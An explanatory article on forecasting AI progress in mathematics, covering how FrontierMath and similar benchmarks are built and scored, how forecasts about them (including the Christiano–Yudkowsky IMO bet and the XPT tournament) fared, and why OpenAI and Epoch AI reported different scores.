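# Forecasting AI Progress in Mathematics: FrontierMath, Other Hard Benchmarks and Expert Predictions

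## Hard mathematics benchmarks and how forecasts about them are scored

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of expert-level mathematics problems for testing AI models, and the best model at the time solved less than 2% of them. In September 2026, 22 months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* solved 40 of 41 problems (97.6%) on a harder set from the same project.

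FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of mathematics problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes and maintains it. While scores rose, survey respondents, prediction-market traders, analysts who fitted curves to data, and working mathematicians forecast how high the next score would be, when a model would reach some level, and when a machine would prove a theorem that people had failed to prove. Whether a forecast came true often depends on details of the test, such as how many attempts the model had and how many of the problems contained mistakes.

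### From school exercises to research problems

Until about 2024, developers mostly measured mathematical ability with GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, and MATH, a set of harder questions from high-school contests. Top models had passed 90% on both by the time FrontierMath appeared. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, give two reasons why models keep reaching such high scores on benchmarks. Models do improve, but many test sets have probably also leaked into their training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Harder questions can keep up with better models, but the questions must also be unpublished to avoid leakage.

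Mathematics competitions supply new questions every year, which reduces the risk that models have already trained on them. They range from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number, to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants write full proofs. Models came to do well on competition questions too. In July 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reported a best result of 88% across a group of high-school competitions. Epoch AI also rated problems from several competitions on a single difficulty scale. Publicly available models solved more than 95% of the problems rated 5 or below, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7.

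Two replacements, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, arrived within a few months of each other. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, including mathematics. FrontierMath covers only mathematics, with problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer. In OpenAI's comparison of September 2026, four models with access to tools scored between 57% and 65% on it.

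### Writing and marking the problems

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the original FrontierMath. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer a computer can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Writers also aimed to make problems "guessproof", so that someone who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

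The public samples listed by Besiroglu and colleagues include a number theory problem on Artin's primitive root conjecture. A number is a primitive root of a prime *p* if its powers, when divided by *p*, leave every remainder from 1 to *p* − 1. For example, the powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7, so 3 is a primitive root of 7. The powers of 2 leave only 2, 4 and 1, so 2 is not. Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that 2 is a primitive root of infinitely many primes, and the theory predicts that these make up about 37.4% of all primes. A marking script can check a proportion of this sort, though not an essay on the conjecture, and a solver can hardly find the proportion to enough digits without the theory.

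The same sample shows how easily mistakes go unnoticed. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, a former Olympiad medallist pointed out that a formula in the problem statement made no sense. The problem had been public for four months, and apparently nobody had told Epoch AI. The problem's author agreed about the formula, and Epoch AI's website now carries a corrected version.

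Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes how a test runs. The model receives the problem, may reason at length, and may write and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. It then submits a short Python function, `answer()`, that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, regardless of the reasoning. The model can use up to one million tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write, but it must submit once it has used 660,000.

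FrontierMath's problems fall into four tiers. Tier 1 is at about undergraduate level, Tier 2 at graduate level and Tier 3 at the level of early research. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives their shares of the base set as 20%, 40% and 40%. Tier 4 is a smaller, later set of research-level problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed a large share of all the problems, so scores on the two versions of the benchmark, v1 and v2, are not directly comparable.

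| | v1: all problems | v1: private | v2: all problems | v2: private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 290 | 295 | 285 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 48 | 43 | 41 |

Only twelve problems are public, and reported scores normally refer to the private ones. But OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has had access to most of the private problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of v1, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI holds back the rest, which allows a check for leakage. A much better score by an OpenAI model on the problems the company had seen would be a warning sign.

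Marking only the answer also gives models credit for answers reached partly by guesswork. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 records of an OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, working on FrontierMath problems. The model reached the correct answer in 13. In a substantial minority of those 13, it had "cheesed" the problem, for example by guessing that a pattern held and using it without attempting the proof that the problem's author had in mind. The sample is small and the model is old, but the format allows any model to do this. A FrontierMath score is therefore best read as measuring how often a model with a computer reaches the right answer. Proof-writing is a separate skill, so forecasters who inferred it from FrontierMath scores were taking a risk.

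### Tries and luck

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts, and it can be much higher. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one attempt. The figure rose to 35% with two attempts, 43% with eight, and 46% with 32. Each doubling added less than the one before, and ten of the unsolved problems remained unsolved after 100 more attempts each.

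Pass@1 is the better guide for someone using the model today, who has no answer key for picking out the one correct attempt in 32. Pass@N is more informative about the near future, because a model's successor may reliably solve problems that the model solves only occasionally. When Epoch AI pooled every run of every model it had on file, 57% of the problems had at least one correct answer, nearly double the share solved in the best single run. Epoch roughly guessed that this figure would level off below 70% if the same models were run endlessly.

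Comparisons with people have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong mathematics students and subject experts four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and the model o4-mini solved 22% in one attempt. But 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team, which is roughly a pass@8 score for humans. The model was therefore either slightly ahead of people or well behind them, depending on which figure is used as the human score.

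Luck enters in another way, through the small number of problems. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% on problems like those in Tier 4. Its score on the 41 private problems will vary with the particular problems in the set, and the standard error gives the typical size of that variation. For a success rate *p* and *n* problems the formula is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/41) ≈ 0.078,

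or 7.8 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors, so this model could plausibly score anywhere from 34% to 66%. On the 285 private problems of Tiers 1–3 the standard error would be only 3 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro 19% ± 6 on Tier 4 and 38% ± 3 on Tiers 1–3. Those margins match one standard error, so a reader who wants 95% confidence should double them.

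The gaps between models need the same caution. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by a margin of one problem, which is not statistically significant. A second run of the same model also solved six of the 48 problems, but only four of them were among the six solved in the first run. Larger gaps can also be hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not, the opposite of what leakage would produce. That 30-point difference is about two standard errors, and Epoch AI reported it as not significant.

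### Ceiling and saturation

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could get. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a solver who always answers correctly will score about 95%. When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in roughly one in 20 of the problems they reviewed a second time. The true figure was far higher, and the v2 update dealt with errors in 42% of problems. A forecast of 90% on v1 therefore depended on the accuracy of the reference answers as well as on the models' ability.

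A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a clear example, because six recent models in OpenAI's September 2026 table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Scores on Tier 4 (v2) in the same table range from 73.2% to 97.6%, so that benchmark still separates GPT-6 Astra from weaker models. However, it can no longer measure progress beyond GPT-6 Astra, which has only one problem left to solve.

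A model's last few failures on a saturated test may be weak evidence about its ability. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong, although the model is far beyond school arithmetic. The question is a trick question, probably by accident, and people get it wrong too. This makes the end of a score curve hard to forecast, since models may keep improving at full speed while the score hardly moves.

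### Judging a forecast

The simplest forecast is a single number. In a survey this is usually the median, the value with half of the answers above it and half below. If the median forecast for a benchmark is 40% and the result is 55%, the group was 15 points too low. One such miss proves little, but over many questions results should land above the median about half the time, and a group whose medians keep falling short is too cautious. Questions about AI are not independent, however. One unexpectedly strong model can push the results on ten benchmarks above their medians at once, so those ten misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

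A median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Someone who expects 40% give or take 5 has made a much bolder claim than someone who expects 40% give or take 30, and a result of 55% should count more against the first forecaster. A fuller forecast assigns probabilities across the possible results. On Manifold, a website where people trade on forecasts with play money, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* divided the possible best scores at the end of 2025 into ten ranges. Early on, traders gave a 50% probability to a best score of 10–20% and a 28% probability to 20–30%. In a later snapshot, those probabilities were 61% and 22%.

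The Brier score measures how accurate such probabilities are. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. With the later figure of 61% for the 10–20% range, the Brier score is (0.61 − 1)² ≈ 0.15 if the best score falls in that range and (0.61 − 0)² ≈ 0.37 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always gets 0.25, which is a useful baseline. For a question with several ranges, one can add up the squared differences for all of them.

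The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is again better, although some websites flip the sign. With the later market figures, the score is −ln 0.61 ≈ 0.49 for a result in the 10–20% range and −ln 0.22 ≈ 1.51 for one in the 20–30% range. The traders also gave a 1.9% probability to a result above 90%, which would have scored 3.96. If they had given it 0% and it had happened, their score would have been infinite.

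Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty. The two rules differ in how they penalize forecasters who thought an event very unlikely when it then happens. A forecaster who gave the event 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.01% gets almost exactly 1.00. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. In a field with sudden jumps, the logarithmic score is therefore better at identifying forecasters who had almost ruled a jump out.

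Neither rule gives credit for a near miss, which can be harsh on small benchmarks. With 48 private problems in v1 of Tier 4, nine correct answers give a score of 18.8% and ten give 20.8%. That one problem decides which range is correct and would have tripled the later market's logarithmic penalty, even though luck alone can easily shift a model's score by several problems.

Resolution criteria are the written rules that determine whether and when a forecast question has come true. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* excludes pass@N because mathematicians have to commit to one answer. It also bars a system from spending more on computing than a human would be paid for the same task, and it allows a score to be adjusted or disqualified if training data leaked. Such clauses can matter more than the forecast. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored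 32% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11% with the publicly available version. A question that asked only whether the model would pass 20% would have had two defensible answers.

### A score, a date or a theorem

Some forecast questions, such as those on the Manifold markets, ask what the score will be on a fixed date. These are the easiest to check because they always resolve on time. Others ask when models will reach a given score. In October 2025, for example, Epoch AI noted that its projections had models reaching 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. A forecast of this kind can stay open for years, and until a model reaches the score, one can only say that the forecast has not yet failed or is already late.

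The same misjudgement can look large when measured as an error in the score and small when measured as an error in the date, or the reverse. Benchmark scores tend to climb slowly, then steeply, then slowly again near the ceiling. When the best score is rising by 5 points a month, a forecaster whose timing is off by three months will miss the score by 15 points. Near the ceiling, where the best score might rise by half a point a month, an error of only 2 points in the score becomes an error of four months in the date. Comparing two forecasters by the size of their errors is therefore unfair unless the comparison accounts for how fast scores were rising at the point each of them forecast.

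Other forecasting questions are about real mathematical results. A typical one is when an AI system will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 with a prize of $1 million each. An open conjecture has no score that rises over time, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. The resolution criteria have to specify how much human help is acceptable and who decides whether a proof is correct.

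Success on a benchmark is also an uncertain guide to such questions, because benchmark problems are known to have been solved already. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures from the list of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. The systems had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, which had missed only one problem in Tier 4, scored 3%.

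## Forecasts about the MATH dataset and Olympiad gold, 2021–2025

In August 2021, the best AI model solved 6.9% of MATH, a dataset of high-school contest problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH, wanted to know how quickly that figure would rise, so he commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests with cash prizes. Over the next 14 months, two AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether a machine would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and participants in a large forecasting tournament answered questions about both MATH and the IMO. Most of these forecasts were too low, some by a wide margin.

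### The Hypermind forecasts

Steinhardt asked people to predict the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions as well as single numbers. The table compares their combined forecasts with the results.

| By 30 June | Forecast made in 2021 | Best MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
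| 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last two results are lower bounds, because a record can only rise. The 94.8% figure comes from a Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), about the best score by the start of 2025. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts.

Models' scores on the MATH dataset rose 43 percentage points in the first year, when forecasters had expected a rise of about six. The 2022 result fell outside the forecasters' 90% interval, the range they thought had a 90% chance of containing it. The 2025 result also fell outside their range for that year, which was roughly 40% to 60%. Models had almost reached the 2025 forecast by June 2022.

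The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. The size of a single miss can therefore depend partly on the date a result is published. The later results are better evidence that the forecasters underestimated the pace, because a delay of a few days would not have made the 21% forecast for 2023 accurate.

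Steinhardt had also asked forecasters about three other benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%, again outside the 90% interval. The two large misses, on MATH and MMLU, were both on tests of language models. On the other two benchmarks, forecasters were slightly low for a video-recognition test and slightly high for a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

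AI researchers might have done no better at the time. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high and thought a system solving 80% of MATH would be extremely impressive. When his group released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. In his workshop talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) discussed what people should and should not conclude from the forecasting error.

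### A better second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% probability to a result that low or lower. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had over MATH and MMLU together. Hypermind also ran a new round, which closed in August 2022. Its forecasters did well on MATH, with a narrow range that contained the result, but their MMLU forecasts were far too low for the second year running.

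Steinhardt's reasoning is more informative than his score because he listed in advance where gains might come from. He thought that better ways of choosing among a model's many answers could easily add 8 points, and that further training on mathematical data could add about 5. Better chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering, could add another 3 to 5. He did not expect all of these to happen, but he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points.

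The actual gain was about 19 points, achieved by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt roughly estimated that 11 points came from GPT-4 being larger than Minerva and having better and longer general training. He attributed another 8 to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that had reached the correct answer, and subtracted one because it was trained on less mathematical text. He had foreseen most of these sources, but forgot that a larger model would usually be trained on more data too.

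The rules also lowered the 2023 score. The same OpenAI work included a better method of choosing among answers that added about 10 points, but it relied on training data that the rules did not allow. Weeks later, another group reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs. Readers commenting on Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether such a score should count, since many competitions ban calculators and a short program can find some answers by trying every possibility.

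### Eight per cent against sixteen

While the Hypermind forecasts were running, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a harder test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both work on the risks of advanced AI and have long disagreed about how suddenly it will arrive. In November 2021, Christiano gave an 8% probability to an AI winning IMO gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano recorded these predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

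The conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI system that could win gold under contest rules. Developers had to build the system before the contest, so that it could not have learned the answers, and it had to work within the contest's time limits. They also had to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky objected that the release requirement could make a prediction false even though the technology existed, and stated his own forecast as a probability that the capability would exist by the end of 2025.

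This left two versions of the deadline. A system finished in October 2025 that could have won gold in July would satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he preferred "built before the IMO" because it was much more precise. Traders there argued about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems in early 2025, and Christiano later replied that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

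Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He defined the hardest problem in advance as usually problem 6, but problem 3 when the subjects of the two suggested that problem 6 might be easier for a machine.

He wanted this second question because he thought a gold medal depended heavily on luck. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and some types of problem, such as geometry, are far easier for computers than for people. With four contests to choose from, he expected at least one to suit machines unusually well. A former IMO silver medallist who had served on another olympiad's jury went further, replying that a dedicated geometry program might already score 14 of the 42 points, so a system could win gold without being able to solve the most inventive problems.

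The numbers reflected a wider disagreement. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily as developers scaled it up, with large economic effects well before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky thought the future would be harder to predict and expected less warning of that kind. He pointed out that several of Christiano's views implied events that Yudkowsky thought less likely, such as the world economy doubling within four years, before AI ended the world. Christiano thought people understood AI well enough to have "the right to be surprised" by a gold medal.

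He also stated in advance how much a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, would rise from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

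The bet could not settle much between the two world views, because both men thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would provide one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since log₂(16/8) = 1. Without one, Christiano would gain only log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable would therefore favour Yudkowsky by two to one after a gold medal, and Christiano by about 1.1 to one otherwise. Christiano added that even this might be too large an update, because neither of them had thought much about the question.

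Other people gave higher probabilities. One reader of Christiano's post estimated 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Early in the Manifold market, a trader bet the price down from 58% to 40% and still thought it too high, but complained about having to lock up play money for years to profit.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

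The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute put both questions to a larger group in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament had four stages over four months. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, explained their reasoning in writing, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

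Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters did not change each other's views much on the tournament's main subject, threats to humanity's existence, despite all the discussion and the rewards for good arguments.

Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH came out during the tournament, just before the superforecasters submitted their first answers around July 2022. Many of them seem not to have heard of it. The superforecasters gave the best score for 2024 only a 5% chance of exceeding 55%. The AI experts knew of Minerva's result or reacted to it in time, and their median forecast for 2024 was 80%. By the final stage, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's comparison of 12.7% with 50.3% as a warning against underestimating progress.

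Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with events in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Superforecasters had given the MATH result a probability of 9.3%, and experts had given it 21.4%. For IMO gold by July 2025, they had given probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively. Across these two questions and two language benchmarks, MMLU and QuALITY, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

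The experts' advantage is large, but it comes from four closely related questions, so they are not four independent tests. There may also have been few AI specialists, since Hadshar reports that only five to nine answered each of the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. Across all the questions that had resolved by 2025, on topics from biological weapons to solar power, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate.

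The participants expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. General caution about new technology therefore doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 that its systems had reached silver-medal standard on that year's IMO problems. The main one, AlphaProof, wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. It exceeded the contest's time limits, so a gold medal won this way would probably not have satisfied Christiano's conditions. He had put the chance of a silver or bronze at about 20%, and had said that neither would count in Yudkowsky's favour. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) treated AlphaProof as a high baseline for the following year.

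In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Their systems solved the same five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), its experimental, unreleased language model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as stressing that the method was general and not narrowly specialised for the task.

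Some readers initially doubted that the announcement met the terms of the bet, while the price on Manifold rose to 93%. The market later resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. The Forecasting Research Institute also counted the July results as gold. The four forecasts score as follows under the rules from the previous section (lower is better).

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
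|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |

Someone who answered 50% would have scored 0.25 and 0.69, better than all four. The comparison is slightly unfair because the tournament closed after the 2022 contest, so its participants had one fewer chance of a gold medal to consider. But they had seen Minerva, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had not.

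Other questions about Olympiad gold had stricter conditions. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires the system to be open source, which neither winning model was. It stayed open after the contest, with an estimate of August 2026. A market with about $1 million in trades, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, depended on whether the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a separate prize competition, recognised a winner. Some traders paid 99.9 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the answer was no. A forecaster who correctly expected AI to reach gold standard in 2025 could therefore have lost money by overlooking who would decide the question.

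Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem fared better than his forecast about gold. Neither company's system solved problem 6, the problem his rule selected. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest happened to be a poor test, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Five full solutions were just enough for gold. This is close to the lucky year Christiano had worried about, and he had written in 2022 that gold without the hardest problems would change his views less. The gold result still counts against his 8% forecast, since he knew this could happen when he chose the number.

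### Why the forecasts were too low

Perhaps the Hypermind forecasters didn't try very hard, or couldn't express what they believed. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and the website limited how wide their distributions could be. One participant also suspected that showing the current score next to each question had anchored uninformed forecasters to it.

Low pay and the website's limits seem unlikely to have been the main causes. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later thought that the 2022 result on MATH would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limits. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using any distribution they liked. They gave models only about a 25% chance of exceeding 50.3% by 2026, a score Minerva reached in 2022.

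Anchoring is harder to rule out. In their first answers in the tournament, the superforecasters seem to have started from the displayed score of 7% and added a cautious amount, and their forecasts rose once they learned of Minerva. But sensible forecasters would have raised their estimates after such a result anyway, so the rise doesn't prove anchoring. The IMO is a better test because AI had no comparable score there in 2022 for them to start from. The superforecasters thought gold even less likely than the MATH result, so anchoring on a displayed score cannot fully explain their low forecasts.

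Forecasters had little data on either subject. In 2021 researchers had tested little more than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MATH, and both scored so low that forecasters could infer almost nothing about how fast better models would improve. Forecasts for the following year were much better, once Minerva had provided a second, much higher score. But the shortage of data doesn't explain why so many forecasters chose narrow intervals near the bottom of the scale, since having little data is a reason for wide ones. They could have learned from results on other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. A forecaster who took that case seriously would have given a jump like Minerva's a modest but real probability.

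New methods seem to explain more. When the Hypermind forecasters answered in 2021, researchers had not yet shown how much chain-of-thought prompting helps on mathematics problems. Minerva combined it with specialised training and a vote among many sampled answers. Steinhardt made his better forecast a year later, when these techniques were public and he could estimate how much more each would improve results. The IMO followed a similar pattern. Christiano had been thinking about theorem proving, a small field with little investment, but the winning systems were language models that wrote ordinary proofs. OpenAI credited more computing time for each answer and general-purpose reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for successful attempts.

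Nobody could have listed all these methods in 2021, but a forecaster can allow for inventions without naming them, for example by extending past trends, because past scores already include the effect of earlier inventions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the whole tournament, individual participants failed to beat a rule that simply continued the current trend. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. It would have helped little on MATH in 2021, when the trend consisted of a few very low scores, and not at all on Olympiad gold.

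## FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and the one-year forecasts for 2025

When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, no model scored above 2%, so forecasters had little more to go on than they had for MATH in 2021. At the end of that month, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, opened a survey on what the best score would be by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

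The FrontierMath forecasts look much more accurate than those for MATH and Olympiad gold, which missed by a wide margin. However, three weeks into the survey OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, so some people answered knowing of a jump that others had not foreseen. OpenAI and Epoch AI also got very different scores for the same models, so it is hard to say how much progress there was to predict. The question covered the v1 versions of the problems now called Tiers 1–3, because Epoch AI did not add Tier 4 until the summer of 2025 and corrected both sets in 2026.

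### Scores from launch to the end of 2025

| Date | Model | Score on Tiers 1–3 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | about 25% | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 32% | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 11% | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| By October 2025 | GPT-5 | 25–29% | Epoch AI |
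| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 31.0% | OpenAI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 40.3% | OpenAI |
| End of 2025 | Best score on record | 40.7% | Epoch AI |

*AI 2025 Forecasts*, by the survey's organisers Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), gives the launch scores and notes that each model had a single trial. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the 40.3%, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1.

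The best score in the table jumps, falls and recovers because the table mixes results from two testers, OpenAI and Epoch AI. OpenAI's figures reached 32% in January 2025 and were no higher in November, while Epoch AI's rose throughout the year, from about 10% to 40.7%. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) uses only Epoch AI's evaluations, which is safer for measuring a trend. By December, OpenAI's figure was 40.3% and Epoch AI's was 40.7%, a difference of one problem out of 290.

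### Why OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores

The results from OpenAI and Epoch AI differed most for o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's evaluation and 11% in Epoch AI's. OpenAI (2025) counted only the model's first attempt at each problem, let it reason at length and use a Python tool, and called the numbers provisional.

Glazer, the mathematician who led the FrontierMath project, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI published its test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reported that the result, about 10%, matched the lower score OpenAI had published in December. Most of the discrepancy therefore came from running the same model in two different ways, and the headlines had used the higher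 score.

Extra computation probably explains much of it. A company can have a model reason for far longer than usual, or produce many answers and submit the most common one. Submitting the most common answer still counts as one attempt, because the model has no access to the answer key. Glazer did not know which techniques OpenAI had used, but he had the records of the high-scoring o3-mini run. They were extremely long and showed the model questioning its reasoning, catching many of its errors and going back to try something else. He was fairly sure that the public had no way to get such performance from the model.

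Epoch AI's own scores also varied with the settings, but much less. GPT-5 scored 25% at medium reasoning effort and 27% at high effort. With ten times the usual token limit, it scored 29% at medium effort. As Epoch AI noted, GPT-5 had run out of tokens on only 3% of problems under the usual limit, so the higher limit probably accounts for at most three of the four percentage points gained at medium effort, and chance for the rest.

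Tools are a weaker explanation for the gap between 32% and 11%, because Epoch AI also lets models run Python. They may explain why the scores in OpenAI's o3-mini chart, which are for the model without tools, are lower than its headline figure. Even without tools, OpenAI's scores seem higher than Epoch AI's. A trader on Manifold noticed that OpenAI reported 5.8% for the older model o1-mini on one attempt, while the model had scored about 1% in Epoch AI's launch test.

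The two organisations may also have used different problems. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had tested o3 on a November 2024 version with 180 problems, while its own test used 290 problems from February 2025. The newer version was harder, since the share of Tier 3 problems had risen from 25% to 40%. OpenAI's figures for o3-mini allow a rough check of how much this matters. The model solved 28% of Tier 3 and 32% overall, so if OpenAI used the older version, the average on Tiers 1 and 2 was

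(32 − 0.25 × 28)/0.75 ≈ 33.3%.

With the newer mix of tiers, the overall score would have been 0.6 × 33.3 + 0.4 × 28 ≈ 31.2%. The change in difficulty would have lowered the model's score by less than one point, out of a gap of 21 points.

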